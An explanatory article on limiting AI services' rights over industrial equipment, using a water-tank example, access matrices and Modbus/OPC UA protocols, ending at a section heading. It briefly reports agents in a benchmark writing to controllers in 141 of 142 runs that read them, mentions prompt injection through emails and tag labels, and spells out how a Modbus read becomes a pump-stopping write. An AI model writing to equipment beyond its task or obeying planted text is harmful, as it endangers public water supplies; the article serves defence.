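# Least authority for AI services in cyber-physical systems: separating the right to view data from the right to command equipment

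## What is a cyber-physical system, and where does AI connect to it?

A cyber-physical system joins computers to physical equipment. Sensors measure what the equipment is doing, software calculates what should change, and actuators such as valves, motors and circuit breakers make the change. Power grids, waterworks, factories, and the heating and ventilation systems of large buildings work this way. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls a physical process, as distinct from office information technology (IT).

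AI services now read data from these systems, and some also send commands back. An AI service here means any AI model, assistant or agent connected to a plant's data or equipment, whether it runs on site or on a vendor's servers. Much of the work people want from such a service requires very little power over the equipment. Forecasting tomorrow's water demand, for instance, requires a long record of readings but no ability to start a pump. Least authority is the principle of giving each part of a system no more power to cause effects than its task needs. For an AI service in a plant, this means granting separate rights to view data, to command equipment, to configure how equipment will respond in future and to release a prepared change. Separating these rights limits the damage when a model errs or when an attacker takes over the service, a sensor, a staff account or a network that connects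 to the plant.

### The control loop

The basic unit of control is a loop, which NIST, the US standards agency, describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller runs the value and a target, called the setpoint, through a control algorithm and sends the result to an actuator. The actuator changes the process, the sensor measures the change, and the cycle repeats. Cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer used almost only for this task.

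A water utility with one storage tank is a simple example. The tank is 100 square metres in area and 5 metres high, so it holds 500 cubic metres. An inlet pump delivers at most 180 cubic metres an hour. A controller reads the tank's level and sets the pump's speed, and a database called a historian records the measurements over time. An AI service forecasts demand and flags faults.

The tank's level changes each hour by the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the tank's area. With the pump at full speed and nobody drawing water, the level climbs 1.8 metres an hour, or 3 centimetres a minute, and an empty tank fills in about 2 hours 47 minutes.

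Suppose the setpoint is 3 metres and the town draws a steady 90 cubic metres an hour. A control rule could run the pump without human involvement, setting it to 90 when the level is on target, adding 18 for every 10 centimetres of shortfall and subtracting 18 for every 10 centimetres of excess, within limits of 0 and 180. If the level falls to 2.8 metres, the rule sets the pump to 126 cubic metres an hour. That is 36 more than the town draws, so the tank begins to recover at 36 centimetres an hour, and the surplus shrinks as the level nears 3 metres.

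Loops can also nest, with one loop producing the setpoint for another. An AI service that raised the tank's setpoint to 4 metres ahead of a busy morning would be an outer loop. It would make the pump speed up without sending it a command.

### From the pump to the office network

People work one level above the controller. Operators watch the process and change setpoints at a console, which engineers call a human-machine interface. Engineers write the controller's program on an engineering workstation and load it from there. Where the equipment is spread over a wide area, as in water distribution, pipelines and power grids, a control centre supervises it remotely, an arrangement called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). In one NIST example, the centre polls its field sites every 5 or every 60 seconds and sends new setpoints as needed. The office network is beyond the control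 centre and often has its own connection to the plant so that managers can see production.

The Purdue model is the usual way to describe this arrangement. It sorts a plant's devices and networks into levels from 0 to 5. The levels and AI uses below follow *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), written with other US agencies and agencies from six other countries.

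| Level | What sits there | At the water utility | AI uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Level sensor, inlet pump | Supplying data to train models; spotting large deviations |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC that sets the pump's speed | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Operator console | Early detection of equipment faults, with alerts to operators |
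| 3 | Supervision of the site | Historian, engineering workstation | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Billing, planning, email | Language models and agents for office workflow; joint analysis of OT and IT data |

Prediction and fault detection are mostly used at levels 0 to 3, close to the machinery, while large language models are mostly used at levels 4 and 5 and may work on data exported from the plant. CISA lists several properties that could explain the split. Language models usually have randomness built into their output, so the same input can produce different answers, and they can produce plausible falsehoods. AI systems in general may also fail to meet the strict timing requirements of control work. The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in a plant.

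The same guidance describes a fictional example from the lower levels, in which an AI system predicts failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The system needs past sensor readings, maintenance records and enough computing power to process them in near-real time. None of these involves sending the generator a command. The main risk the agencies name in this example is that staff replace a part too early.

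A service's level shows where it sits, but not how dangerous it is, because location does not determine what the service can do. A fault detector inside the controller at level 1 may be unable to change the pump's speed, while a language model at level 4 with a login to the engineering workstation could replace the controller's whole program. Vendors are also making the levels less distinct by selling some OT devices with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. CISA expects increasingly sophisticated devices whose AI helps engineer and modify the control itself.

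AI agents make the difference between location and reach more important. An AI agent is software that uses AI models to process data, make decisions and start actions without waiting for a person to carry out each step. Agents that read text are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone plants text in the material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. At the water utility, that text could be in a maintenance note or a supplier's email, and the harm would depend on what the agent could do.

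### Why a wrong write matters more here than in an office

To write to a device is to change a value, setting or program in it. In an office, a wrong write usually damages information. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), guidance on removing automatic trust from industrial networks, notes that OT directly controls physical processes, whereas the effects of an IT incident are often limited to data or the availability of a service. An office that overwrites a file can restore last night's copy. The utility can restore a setpoint just as easily, but doing so does not recover water that has already overflowed.

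Loss of pressure is worse than a spill. When pressure in a water main falls, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, as the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) point out in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). Restoring the old setting does not remove that water.

Speed is part of the problem because a controller acts on a wrong value at its next cycle. NIST notes that people may be unable to meet the timing that some processes require, which is why automatic controllers run them. The tank would take 67 minutes to overflow from 3 metres, even with the pump at full speed and the town drawing no water, so an alert operator could step in. Many machines leave far less time to intervene.

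Staff also cannot always respond to a problem by switching equipment off. An IT department can disconnect or restart a suspect computer, and a short outage is a nuisance. At the utility, if a pump is stopped while the town draws 90 cubic metres an hour, 3 metres of water last 3 hours 20 minutes. NIST observes that operators of many industrial processes must plan outages days or weeks ahead, and that rebooting may not be acceptable at all. Failures can also spread. In one NIST example, a broken microwave link leaves a power grid's control centre unable to monitor and control a large generating unit. The unit goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance grows into a blackout that reaches refineries and water treatment works.

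NIST puts the working life of OT at 10 to 15 years or sometimes longer, compared with three to five years for typical office IT, and CISA describes OT lifecycles of decades. Many older devices lack encryption, error logging or even password protection, and may not have the memory or computing power to support them. Both the vendor and the plant need to test updates, and installing them requires a planned outage. A utility that connects an AI service this year will therefore often connect it to a controller that was not designed for one, so any limits the service needs will have to come largely from the surrounding equipment and networks.

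Attacks so far have done less damage than this reasoning might suggest. Sabin (2026), in the Axios article *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, reviewed a wave of attacks on American water systems and a British power plant and found only limited disruption. Some towns saw changes in water pressure and issued precautionary boil-water notices. The power plant reportedly shut down for four days without affecting the wider supply, though the type of plant and the devices involved remained unknown. These incidents are good evidence that outsiders can reach the equipment, but they don't establish how much harm a determined attempt at damage could do.

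### Four places where a compromise can start

An attack or a malfunction can enter the utility's system through the AI service, a sensor, an account or an outside network. It is useful to ask what each of these could make the pump do. The times below start from a level of 3 metres, with the town drawing 90 cubic metres an hour. They leave out any safety system (separate equipment that brings a process to a safe state when it crosses a limit), so they show what the ordinary controls alone would allow.

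If the AI service can only read the historian, it cannot control the pump directly. It can still produce a false forecast, and an operator who relies on it may raise the setpoint by hand. If the service is allowed to write setpoints, it can raise the setpoint without the operator. With a setpoint of 6 metres, which is a metre above the rim, the controller follows its program correctly and runs the pump at full speed however high the water gets. The pump then delivers 90 cubic metres an hour more than the town uses, so the level rises 90 centimetres an hour and the tank overflows after 2 hours 13 minutes.

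A false sensor reading causes the same result without anyone issuing a command. If the reading freezes at 2.5 metres, the rule calculates a shortfall of half a metre and runs the pump at 180, and the pump never slows because the reading never rises. If it freezes at 3.5 metres, the pump stops and the tank runs dry. (A sensor that merely reads half a metre low does much less harm, because the true level settles at 3.5 metres and the pump returns to its normal rate.) The console, the historian and the AI service receive the same frozen figure, so in the first case the people and software best placed to notice the problem would have data showing only a tank that is slow to fill. NIST's list of possible incidents includes inaccurate information that hides an unauthorised change from operators or leads them to take a harmful action.

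A stolen account gives an attacker the permissions of its owner. At the utility, an operator's login lets the attacker use the console to start and stop the pump and change the setpoint. An engineer's login also allows changes to the control rule and the alarm limits, so the tank could overflow without an alarm. An attacker can steal either login outside the plant. CISA describes intruders who enter an office network, collect credentials there and cross into the OT network because the two networks share accounts or login systems.

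The outside network is the route with the most recent evidence. On 30 July 2026 CISA (2026) warned of a sharp increase in attacks on water-sector controllers exposed to the internet, some through cellular modems that operators, vendors or installers had fitted and the utility may never have documented. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that the agency later put the number of internet-exposed water systems targeted that month at more than 100, and that the most common way in was a controller connected directly to such a modem. In principle an attacker with this kind of access could run the utility's pump at any speed from 0 to 180, but the attackers mostly changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, which locked the staff out. Some utilities had to run their equipment by hand for a sustained period and tell residents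 to boil their water. At least one organisation also found altered control programs at several sites.

*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint advisory from the US National Security Agency and four other bodies, describes attackers who used AI-generated scripts disguised as monitoring tools. The agencies judge that the attackers were using read access to learn how their targets worked, so that they could write to them when they chose.

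The harm the July attacks did to each utility depended partly on whether its staff could switch to manual operation. The FBI and EPA found that it also depended on whether the compromised controller was used to monitor equipment or to control it.

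## Which rights over equipment can be separated?

A plant's owner can settle in advance much of what somebody who reaches a controller could change, by granting four rights separately:

- A view right is permission to read measurements, alarms, records or settings.
- A command right is permission to change what equipment does now, for example by starting the pump or moving the setpoint from 3 metres to 4.
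- A configuration right is permission to change how equipment will respond in future. It covers control programs, alarm limits, access rules and firmware, the software built into a device.
- A release right is permission to let a prepared command or change, held until then, take effect.

Someone who has only the release right can let a waiting change through or leave it waiting, but cannot write one. Suppose an engineer prepares a new control program for the pump and the system holds it. An operator with the release right can put the program into service, but would also need a configuration right to edit it first. Until the operator releases the program, it does not affect how the pump runs.

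Industries use the word "release" differently. In drug manufacturing it usually means certifying a finished batch for sale, and in software it means publishing a new version. In computer security it can mean disclosure. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), use "unauthorized information release" for someone reading what they should not, which is a violation of viewing rights. A contract between a plant and an AI vendor should therefore define "release".

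None of the four rights has to include another. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that a saboteur can modify information without seeing it. A harmless example is a remote stop button with no display, which lets someone command equipment without viewing its data.

### An access matrix for the water utility

An access matrix is a table with a row for each person or program, a column for each thing they might use, and the permitted kinds of access in the cells. Miller, in *Robust Composition* (2006), a dissertation on access control, credits the computer scientist Butler Lampson with introducing it. The utility's matrix could look like this:

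| | Level reading | Pump | Setpoint | Control program | Access rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI service | View | View | View | – | – |
| Operator | View | View, command | View, command | View, release | View, release |
| Engineer | View | View | View | View, configure (held) | View, configure (held) |
| Vendor | View | View | – | View, configure (held) | – |
| Safety system | View (own sensor) | Command (stop only) | – | – | – |

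"Held" means that a change waits until someone with the release right lets it through. A dash means no permission. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend this default, in which the rules list what is allowed and the system refuses everything else. A mistake in such a list tends to cause a refusal that somebody soon notices, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions allows access that should have been refused, which may go unnoticed for years.

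Only 8 of the 25 cells allow anything beyond viewing. Under the utility's ordinary logins, an engineer can do everything an operator can and more. The matrix removes that overlap, so a thief with the engineer's password could not start the pump directly or put a new program into service alone.

The safety system's command right is narrower than the operator's because it can stop the pump but not start it. Miller shows how to build this kind of right with a short program that creates a counter and two handles on it, which Miller calls facets. One facet can add one to the counter, and the other can subtract one. A program that receives only the subtracting facet cannot raise the counter, because that facet has no operation for doing so. The utility could get the same effect with a relay that cuts the pump's power and a restart button only on the operator's console.

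A matrix records which rights are intended, but something still has to enforce it. *PLCBench* (2026) tested AI agents on laboratory controllers that the researchers had deliberately left writable. Of the 142 runs that read a controller's data, 141 also wrote to it.

### Least privilege, integrity and separation of duty

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege is that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. It is the basic argument for granting rights sparingly in an access matrix. It limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse. In one of their examples, two kinds of airline agent work with the same records but have different rights over them. A reservations agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply, while a boarding agent can also print the passenger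 list for certain flights.

The release right applies another of their principles, separation of privilege, which they trace to an observation by the computer scientist Roger Needham. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people or programs can keep the keys, and no single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to open it. Banks use this arrangement for safe-deposit boxes. At the utility, the engineer's change is held until the operator releases it, so both must act before it takes effect. This protection is lost if one stolen file contains both of their passwords.

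Research on secure computers for the US military in the 1970s gave a reason why the right to change something should follow different rules from the right to see it. Military rules graded information by how secret it was. A single secrecy grade does not work for a database of the country's transport routes, which many ordinary programs consult and which logistics programs depend on in an emergency, because almost nobody should change the database although everyone may read it. The Biba model solves this by also giving every program and every item of data an integrity level, based on the harm that tampering could do.

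Under the strictest version of the model, a program may read only data at its own integrity level or above, and may change only data at its own level or below. If a program *s* reads item *a* and writes item *b*, their levels must satisfy

level(*b*) ≤ level(*s*) ≤ level(*a*).

The same inequality applies at every further step, so information cannot reach a higher integrity level, however many programs it passes through. An AI agent that reads a supplier's email, which has low integrity, could not then write the pump's setpoint, which has high integrity.

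Under the strict version, the utility's operator could not read the AI service's forecast, because the operator changes setpoints and so works at a high level, while the forecast sits at a lower one. A looser version lets everybody read anything and restricts only changes, so readers are responsible for checking what they rely on. Even without a deliberate decision, a plant whose operators act on AI forecasts is in effect using the looser version.

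In another version, the agent's level can change. The agent may read the email, but its level then drops to the email's level, and it can't write the setpoint until someone restarts it. The original designers thought this made general-purpose programming awkward, since a program could lose access to data it needed. An AI agent that starts a fresh session for each task would be less affected.

Separation of duty came into computer security from commerce, largely through a 1987 paper in which David Clark and David Wilson compared commercial and military needs. It requires more than one person to complete a sensitive transaction. For example, one clerk prepares a voucher and a different clerk issues the cheque. A static rule permanently assigns each clerk to one of these jobs, while a dynamic rule lets a clerk do either job, but never both for the same voucher. Nash and Poland described a dynamic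 policy used in business that software could enforce efficiently.

A small utility would probably need the dynamic rule. If it had two engineers, each could prepare changes and release the other's. The matrix cannot express this rule, because a cell records what a person may do to control programs in general, while the rule depends on who prepared a particular change. The system therefore has to store the preparer's identity with each held change and compare it with the releaser's. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) applies the principle to AI agents with privileged access. There, the two parties need to be independent in practice, because two agents that read the same planted text could both be misled by it.

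### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), distinguish permission, which is what the access rules directly allow a program to do, from authority, which is every effect the program can cause, including through other programs that respond to it. They find it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle of least privilege was meant to minimise permission or authority, and they see "an enormous difference" between the two.

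Miller's dissertation illustrates the difference between permission and authority with two users of one computer. Bob has no permission to write to the password file. Alice has permission, and she writes whatever text Bob asks her to. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file, but his permissions don't show it.

The utility's matrix has the same gap. Suppose the utility lets the AI service command the setpoint but leaves its pump cell at "view". Written as a formula, the utility's control rule is

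pump speed = 90 + 180 × (setpoint − level),

within limits of 0 and 180 cubic metres an hour, with the setpoint and level in metres. When the level is 3 metres, a setpoint of 3.5 gives full speed, a setpoint of 2.5 stops the pump, and 3.25 gives 135 cubic metres an hour. Since the service can also read the level, it can keep adjusting the setpoint to get any speed it likes. It has complete authority over the pump without any permission to command it.

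The controller, which doesn't appear in the matrix, uses the level, the setpoint and the control program to command the pump. Anyone who can alter any one of these three inputs can alter the pump's speed, which is why a frozen level sensor can make the tank overflow.

The right to change access rules reaches further still, because its holder can grant other rights. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether a user named O'Hara could ever get at a certain file. To answer this, one must check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change who has access, whether O'Hara can change who may make that change, and so on. At the utility, an engineer who could edit the access rules without anyone's release could grant every right in the matrix.

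Suppose the utility wants a guarantee that the AI service can never run the pump. Miller compares several ways to check a policy of this kind. Looking up current permissions is trivial but unsafe, since it misses indirect routes. The service's actual eventual authority would settle the matter, but it depends on how every program along every route will behave, and Miller regards calculating it as intractable. What an analyst can do is calculate a larger set that is certain to contain it:

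actual authority ⊆ behaviour-based bound ⊆ connections-only bound.

If running the pump is absent from a larger set that contains the service's actual authority, it is absent from that authority too. The connections-only bound assumes that every party might do anything its permissions allow. It is easy to calculate but rejects too much. The operator reads the AI service's forecast and can start the pump, so this bound would rule out any forecasting service whose output an operator reads. The behaviour-based bound also uses what is known about how some components behave. For instance, the safety system's relay can only cut power, so this bound leaves out starting the pump through it. Miller considers this bound both safe and useful. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of permission, authority and their bounds, using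 a small model programming language.

The method needs components whose behaviour someone can establish. A relay or a short control program may qualify, but a language model does not. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model acting as a guard might refuse 99% of unauthorised requests and still allow the other 1%, which an attacker could exploit. An instruction to the AI service never to operate the pump therefore shouldn't count as a limit on its authority.

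How a program receives its task also affects how much authority it needs. Miller and Shapiro compare two ways to copy a file on Unix, a family of operating systems. The command `cp` receives the names of two files and must open them itself, so it needs access to every file the user might name. The command `cat`, used with redirection, receives two files that are already open and needs no other access. Both produce the same copy. An AI service with a login to the historian's server is like `cp`, while one that receives a stream of level readings is like `cat`. The second service follows least authority, and its demand forecast can be just as good.

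### Hard cases

Some everyday operations are hard to classify because their names don't make their effects clear. For example, acknowledging a high-water alarm on a typical console silences the horn and marks the alarm as seen, but doesn't stop the water from rising. This requires a command right over the alarm, because it changes what the alarm equipment is doing now, and other staff may assume that a colleague is handling the problem. It should not require a command right over the pump. On some machines, however, the same button also resets a tripped motor, and pressing it then does require that right. Muting an alarm for the next week requires a configuration right. An AI service that sorts alarms for the operator needs only a view right.

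Some devices have a register (a small store for one value) that clears when anything reads it. Suppose the utility's flow meter counts the water pumped since the last reading, and the historian reads it every hour. At a steady 90 cubic metres an hour, the historian should record 90 each time. If the AI service reads the meter 15 minutes before the historian does, the historian records only 22.5. Reading this register therefore requires a command right, even though the message is an ordinary read request. The simplest solution is to let only the historian read the meter and give the AI service a view right over the historian's copy. A register that holds a fault warning needs more care, because clearing it might let a stopped pump restart.

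Polling, or repeatedly requesting a device's values, can overload an old controller even when each request is harmless on its own. Suppose the controller can answer 20 requests a second and the operator's console needs 5. An AI service that sends 50 requests a second, one for each value it reads, would delay or block the console's requests. The service needs only a view right, but the grant should include a maximum request rate. Saltzer and Schroeder classify this harm separately as "unauthorized denial of use" and note that an intruder can cause it without being able to read or modify the information. They also advise minimising mechanisms shared between users, here the controller's connection. Reading from the historian instead of the controller also avoids the problem.

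Changing an alarm limit requires a configuration right. If the tank's rim is at 5 metres and somebody raises the high-level alarm limit from 4.5 metres to 5.5, the alarm can never sound. A setpoint is also a stored number that affects what equipment does later, so the line between command and configuration is partly a convention here. Changing a setpoint is treated as a command because operators do it in normal running and the pump responds at the controller's next cycle, whereas a bad alarm limit has no visible effect when it is set and can go unnoticed until the emergency the alarm was meant to warn of. A schedule of setpoints for the coming year would be closer to configuration.

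Editing a tag's label requires a configuration right, because a changed label can affect which equipment receives a command. A tag is a named data point, such as "tank level, metres". Renaming it need not affect the controller, but operators choose what to do by reading labels, and swapping the labels of two pumps could lead someone to stop the wrong one. Software may also find a value by its name. The military work on integrity levels warns that checking in advance that a program will touch only certain named files gives no protection if somebody can rename the files. Similarly, if the AI service may write to a tag named "forecast", anyone who can give that name to the setpoint can give the service a command right. A language model may also read the label, so the label is a possible place for prompt injection.

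### Are four rights too coarse?

The right to command is arguably too broad, since it covers acts as different as lowering a setpoint by 10 centimetres and starting a pump against a closed valve. But setting each of the four rights separately for every tag and account might be worse. A plant with 2,000 tags and 40 accounts would need 320,000 yes-or-no decisions, and nobody would keep them all correct.

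The four rights define what kind of effect a grant allows, and the plant can narrow a grant further without adding a fifth right. For example, a grant can cover only one pump, allow only stopping, or set a maximum polling rate. The plant can also reduce the number of decisions by grouping tags and assigning accounts to roles. With 20 groups of tags and 6 roles, the 320,000 decisions become 480. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends a similar approach for AI agents, in which each role has a set of permissions that people have approved in advance and can audit.

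When rights are not separated, software can get more access than it needs. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) reports that add-ons in some current AI agents receive all of the agent's privileges when they load, so an add-on that needs one configuration file can read every file the agent can reach.

A harder version of the objection is that an AI agent's needs change with every request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to comment on one numbered issue in GitLab, a website for software projects. It needs only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the right permissions change, and the agent may already have read untrusted text by the time the system works out the new ones. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues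 (2025) also regard writing policies for many different tasks as a main obstacle to least privilege. They propose software that learns the policies from experience, backed by a separate filter with fixed rules.

This is a serious problem for a general office assistant, but less so for most AI services in a plant. A service that forecasts water demand needs the same readings every day, so a fixed role suits it. An agent that investigates faults is more like the office assistant. The utility could give it extra view rights during an investigation without giving it any command rights.

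Even very fine permissions can miss what several parties are able to do in combination. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes mapping this as a graph of influence. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages, provided that a score reaches a threshold chosen by the organisation. The score is the greatest distance between the things the two agents handle, on a tree of the organisation's resources. If the closest branch that two things share is *D* levels below the top, their distance is

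*F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1),

where *F* is a number from 1 to 2 that rises with sensitivity. Leaving *F* aside, the distance is 1/2 for things in different top-level divisions and 1/8 for things whose closest shared branch is one such division.

Suppose the utility treats its operator as an agent and sets the threshold at 1/2. If the AI service saves its forecast among the office files and the operator also reads plant data, the score is at least 1/2 and the arrow appears. The operator's power to start the pump then counts towards what the AI service could bring about. If the service saves the forecast among the plant's files and the operator reads nothing outside the plant, the score is at most 1/4 and the arrow disappears. Parisel designed the graph to pick out influence across distant parts of an organisation and leaves local interactions to ordinary controls. In a plant, the dangerous step may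 well be a local one, so the threshold would have to be much lower.

Starting at the machinery and working backwards is a more direct way to decide which rights to divide finely. In Miller and Shapiro's model, a program can affect the outside world only by sending a message to an output device it can reach. At the utility, the pump is one such device, and a program can influence it through the controller, the setpoint, the control program, the level sensor or the access rules. Each of these deserves its own narrow grant, while one broad view right may be enough for years of old flow records. However, the operator's screen is also an output device, and a program that sends messages to it could affect the pump through the operator, who can start it.

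## Do controllers and their protocols enforce the difference between reading and writing?

The utility's access matrix gives the AI service only the right to view the setpoint. The service may still be able to change it, depending on how the controller handles write requests. Many controllers carry out any correctly formatted write request. Others can check who sent the request, but often only after an engineer has turned the check on.

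### Modbus marks writes but does not check who sends them

Modbus is a simple and widely used industrial protocol. A client, such as the operator's console, sends a request, and the controller carries it out and replies. Each request contains a function code, which is a number for the kind of operation. EPICS's *Overview of Modbus*, documentation for software that runs many particle accelerators, lists nine codes:

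| Function code | Operation | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Read single bits | Read |
| 3, 4 | Read 16-bit numbers, held in registers | Read |
| 5, 15 | Write one bit or several | Write |
| 6, 16 | Write one register or several | Write |
| 23 | Read and write registers in one request | Both |

A write can operate machinery directly. In an example from the Modbus Organization's *An Introduction to Modbus*, a controller uses code 5 to run a motor in reverse and code 6 to change its speed.

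Suppose register 10 in the utility's controller holds the tank's setpoint in centimetres. A request to read it consists mainly of the function code 3, the address 10 and the number 1, meaning one register. Changing only the function code, from 3 to 6, would turn the message into an instruction to store the value 1 in register 10. The setpoint would drop from 3 metres to 1 centimetre, and the pump would stop.

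The classic Modbus protocol gives a controller no way to check whether a sender is allowed to write. *Modbus TCP*, a guide by the security company SEQRED, lists the protocol's authentication and encryption as "None". *Assessing the Security of OPC UA Deployments* (2020) explains that engineers designed Modbus and similar protocols for isolated networks, where anyone able to send a message was already inside the plant. An AI service that can reach such a controller to read the level can therefore also write the setpoint, unless the controller's settings or something on the network between them prevents it.

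Modbus sorts values into four tables, two read-only and two writable, but placing a value in a read-only table does not guarantee that it cannot be changed. According to the *OPEN MODBUS/TCP SPECIFICATION*, it is "very common" for a device to treat the four tables as overlaying one another. On such a device, a value in a read-only table may also be in a writable one.

### Making a Modbus link read-only

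A firewall filters network traffic, and its simplest rules match the two machines and a port number, which identifies the kind of service one machine offers the other. Classic Modbus uses port 502 for both reads and writes, so a rule that lets the AI service connect to the controller on that port allows both, and a rule that closes the port blocks both. Restricting the direction of traffic doesn't separate them either, because the service has to send the controller a request even to read from it.

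A protocol-aware firewall checks the function code in each message, which is always the eighth byte of a Modbus message on an ordinary TCP network. To make the link read-only, the utility sets the firewall to pass codes 1 to 4 and drop everything else. The service can then read register 10, but any request it sends to write to that register never reaches the controller. The firewall has to check every request, since a client can send reads and writes over the same connection.

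Listing the function codes that may pass is safer than listing those to block, and follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse by default. A rule that blocked only codes 5, 6, 15 and 16 would miss code 23. It would also miss code 22, which changes chosen bits of a register and which Modbus Tools, a maker of test software, lists as "Mask Write Register". Modbus also leaves some codes for vendors to define, so nobody can draw up a complete list of dangerous codes in advance.

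The filter has limits. If reading the flow meter's register clears it, a permitted read will still clear it, so the rule may need to restrict addresses as well as codes. Because Modbus messages carry no proof of identity, the firewall recognises the AI service only by its network address. It also has no effect on traffic that goes around it, for example through a cellular modem wired straight to the controller. (A one-way gateway is stricter, since it lets no request through at all.)

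A newer version of the Modbus protocol moves the permission check into the controller. Under the Modbus Organization's *MODBUS/TCP Security* (2021), the client and the controller connect over port 802, and each proves its identity with a certificate, a digital document that the other can verify. The client's certificate can name a role, such as "Operator". The controller checks every request against its rules for that role and answers a forbidden request with the error "Illegal Function".

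The specification leaves the rules to each product, however, and doesn't require a controller to enforce roles. A controller could comply and still accept writes from every client with a valid certificate. Moving to port 802 can also remove a protection the utility already had, because the new version encrypts its messages and the firewall can no longer read the function code unless it decrypts the traffic first. The utility should confirm that the controller itself refuses writes before retiring the filter. For controllers connected by older serial cables, protection was still only a proposal in December 2025, when the draft *Security Protocol for Modbus Serial Link* was published.

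### Rights built into OPC UA

OPC UA is a newer protocol for exchanging data between industrial equipment and software from different vendors. A server, which may run inside a controller, presents each reading, setpoint or piece of equipment as a node and can set separate permissions on each one. OPC Foundation's *8.55 PermissionType*, part of the standard, defines 17 permissions. Read lets a client see a node's current value, and Write lets it change that value. Call lets it run a method, an operation the server offers, such as a pump's start sequence. Other permissions cover changing stored history, deleting nodes and altering the permissions themselves.

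People and programs receive permissions through roles. The suggested permissions in OPC Foundation's *4.9 Roles* include these:

| Role | See live data | Write | Call methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Yes | No | No |
| Operator | Yes | Some live data | Some |
| Supervisor | Yes | No | Yes |
| Engineer | Not listed | Configuration data | Yes |

The Observer role suits a service that forecasts demand. The Supervisor role also lacks Write permission, but if the utility's server offers a method that starts the pump, a supervisor may be able to start it by calling that method. Anyone verifying that an AI service can only view data therefore has to check for Call permission as well as Write.

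The Call permission can also grant a narrower right than Write. A method that only stops the pump doesn't let its caller start it, much like the one-way counter handles in Miller's dissertation. OPC UA has no separate release permission, but a server could offer a method that puts a prepared control program into service. The utility could let the operator call that method without letting the operator edit the program. It would have to deny the method to the engineer who prepared the change, since the suggested Engineer role can call methods.

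Roles can depend on the program a person is using. In the standard's worked example, an operator named Joe can change a setpoint from the application on an operator station. If he logs in from a generic application, the server gives him only a basic role and refuses the change. This helps protect against an AI assistant that uses an operator's login from another application, provided the server verifies each application's certificate. It would not stop an agent that controls the operator station's own application.

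The server allows a request if any of the account's roles allows it, so adding the Observer role to an Operator account doesn't restrict that account.

How well a plant's equipment enforces the difference between reading and writing depends on the product and its configuration. The OPC Foundation's *4.12 Roles* lets an OPC UA server implement "none, part or all" of the role mechanisms. *Security Analysis of Vendor Implementations of the OPC UA Protocol* (2021) found that 7 of the 48 products and software libraries it surveyed did not support the protocol's security features. *Assessing the Security of OPC UA Deployments* reports that OPC UA isn't secure by default and that following some published setup instructions leaves a server insecure.

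FlowFuse's *OPC UA Protocol Security* (2026) reports a more recent, year-long scan by the security company Bitsight, which by June 2025 had found 14,220 OPC UA devices reachable from the internet. Of these, 51.74% allowed access without authentication. A stranger could not necessarily write to all of those devices, because a server may let anonymous users do little more than browse. Devices exposed to the internet are also probably less secure than average. Even so, thousands of devices used a protocol with detailed access rights but did not require the login that most of those rights depend on.

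### Rights in power systems and homes

IEC 62351-8, an international standard for access control in power systems, defines a common set of roles so that equipment from different makers can interpret them the same way. The roles include viewer, operator, engineer, installer, security administrator and security auditor. An operator can control equipment, such as by opening a circuit breaker, while an engineer works with files and configuration. A certificate can carry the role, so a device in a remote substation can check it without contacting a central login server.

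Matter, a standard for smart-home devices, has four main access levels called View, Operate, Manage and Administer. On a thermostat, View lets an app read the temperature, and Operate lets it change the target. Manage lets it change the target's allowed range, and Administer lets it change who has access. The difference between Operate and Manage is close to the difference between moving the tank's setpoint and changing its alarm limits.

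Each Matter level includes the ones below it, so Matter can't express the engineer's row in the utility's matrix, where the engineer may prepare a new control program for the pump but may not start the pump. This limitation is minor in a home, where the same person usually does both. A Matter device can also restrict a grant to one of its functions, so an app can be allowed to operate the lights but not to open the door.

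The systems compare with the four rights as follows:

| Right | Classic Modbus | OPC UA | IEC 62351-8 | Matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View | Codes 1–4, open to all | Read, ReadHistory | Viewer | View |
| Command | Write codes, open to all | Write, Call | Operator | Operate |
| Configuration | Write codes or vendors' own codes | Write on settings; permissions for changing nodes and access | Engineer, installer, security administrator | Manage, Administer |
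| Release | None | None, though a method can serve | No separate role | None |

### When the server mistakes the sender

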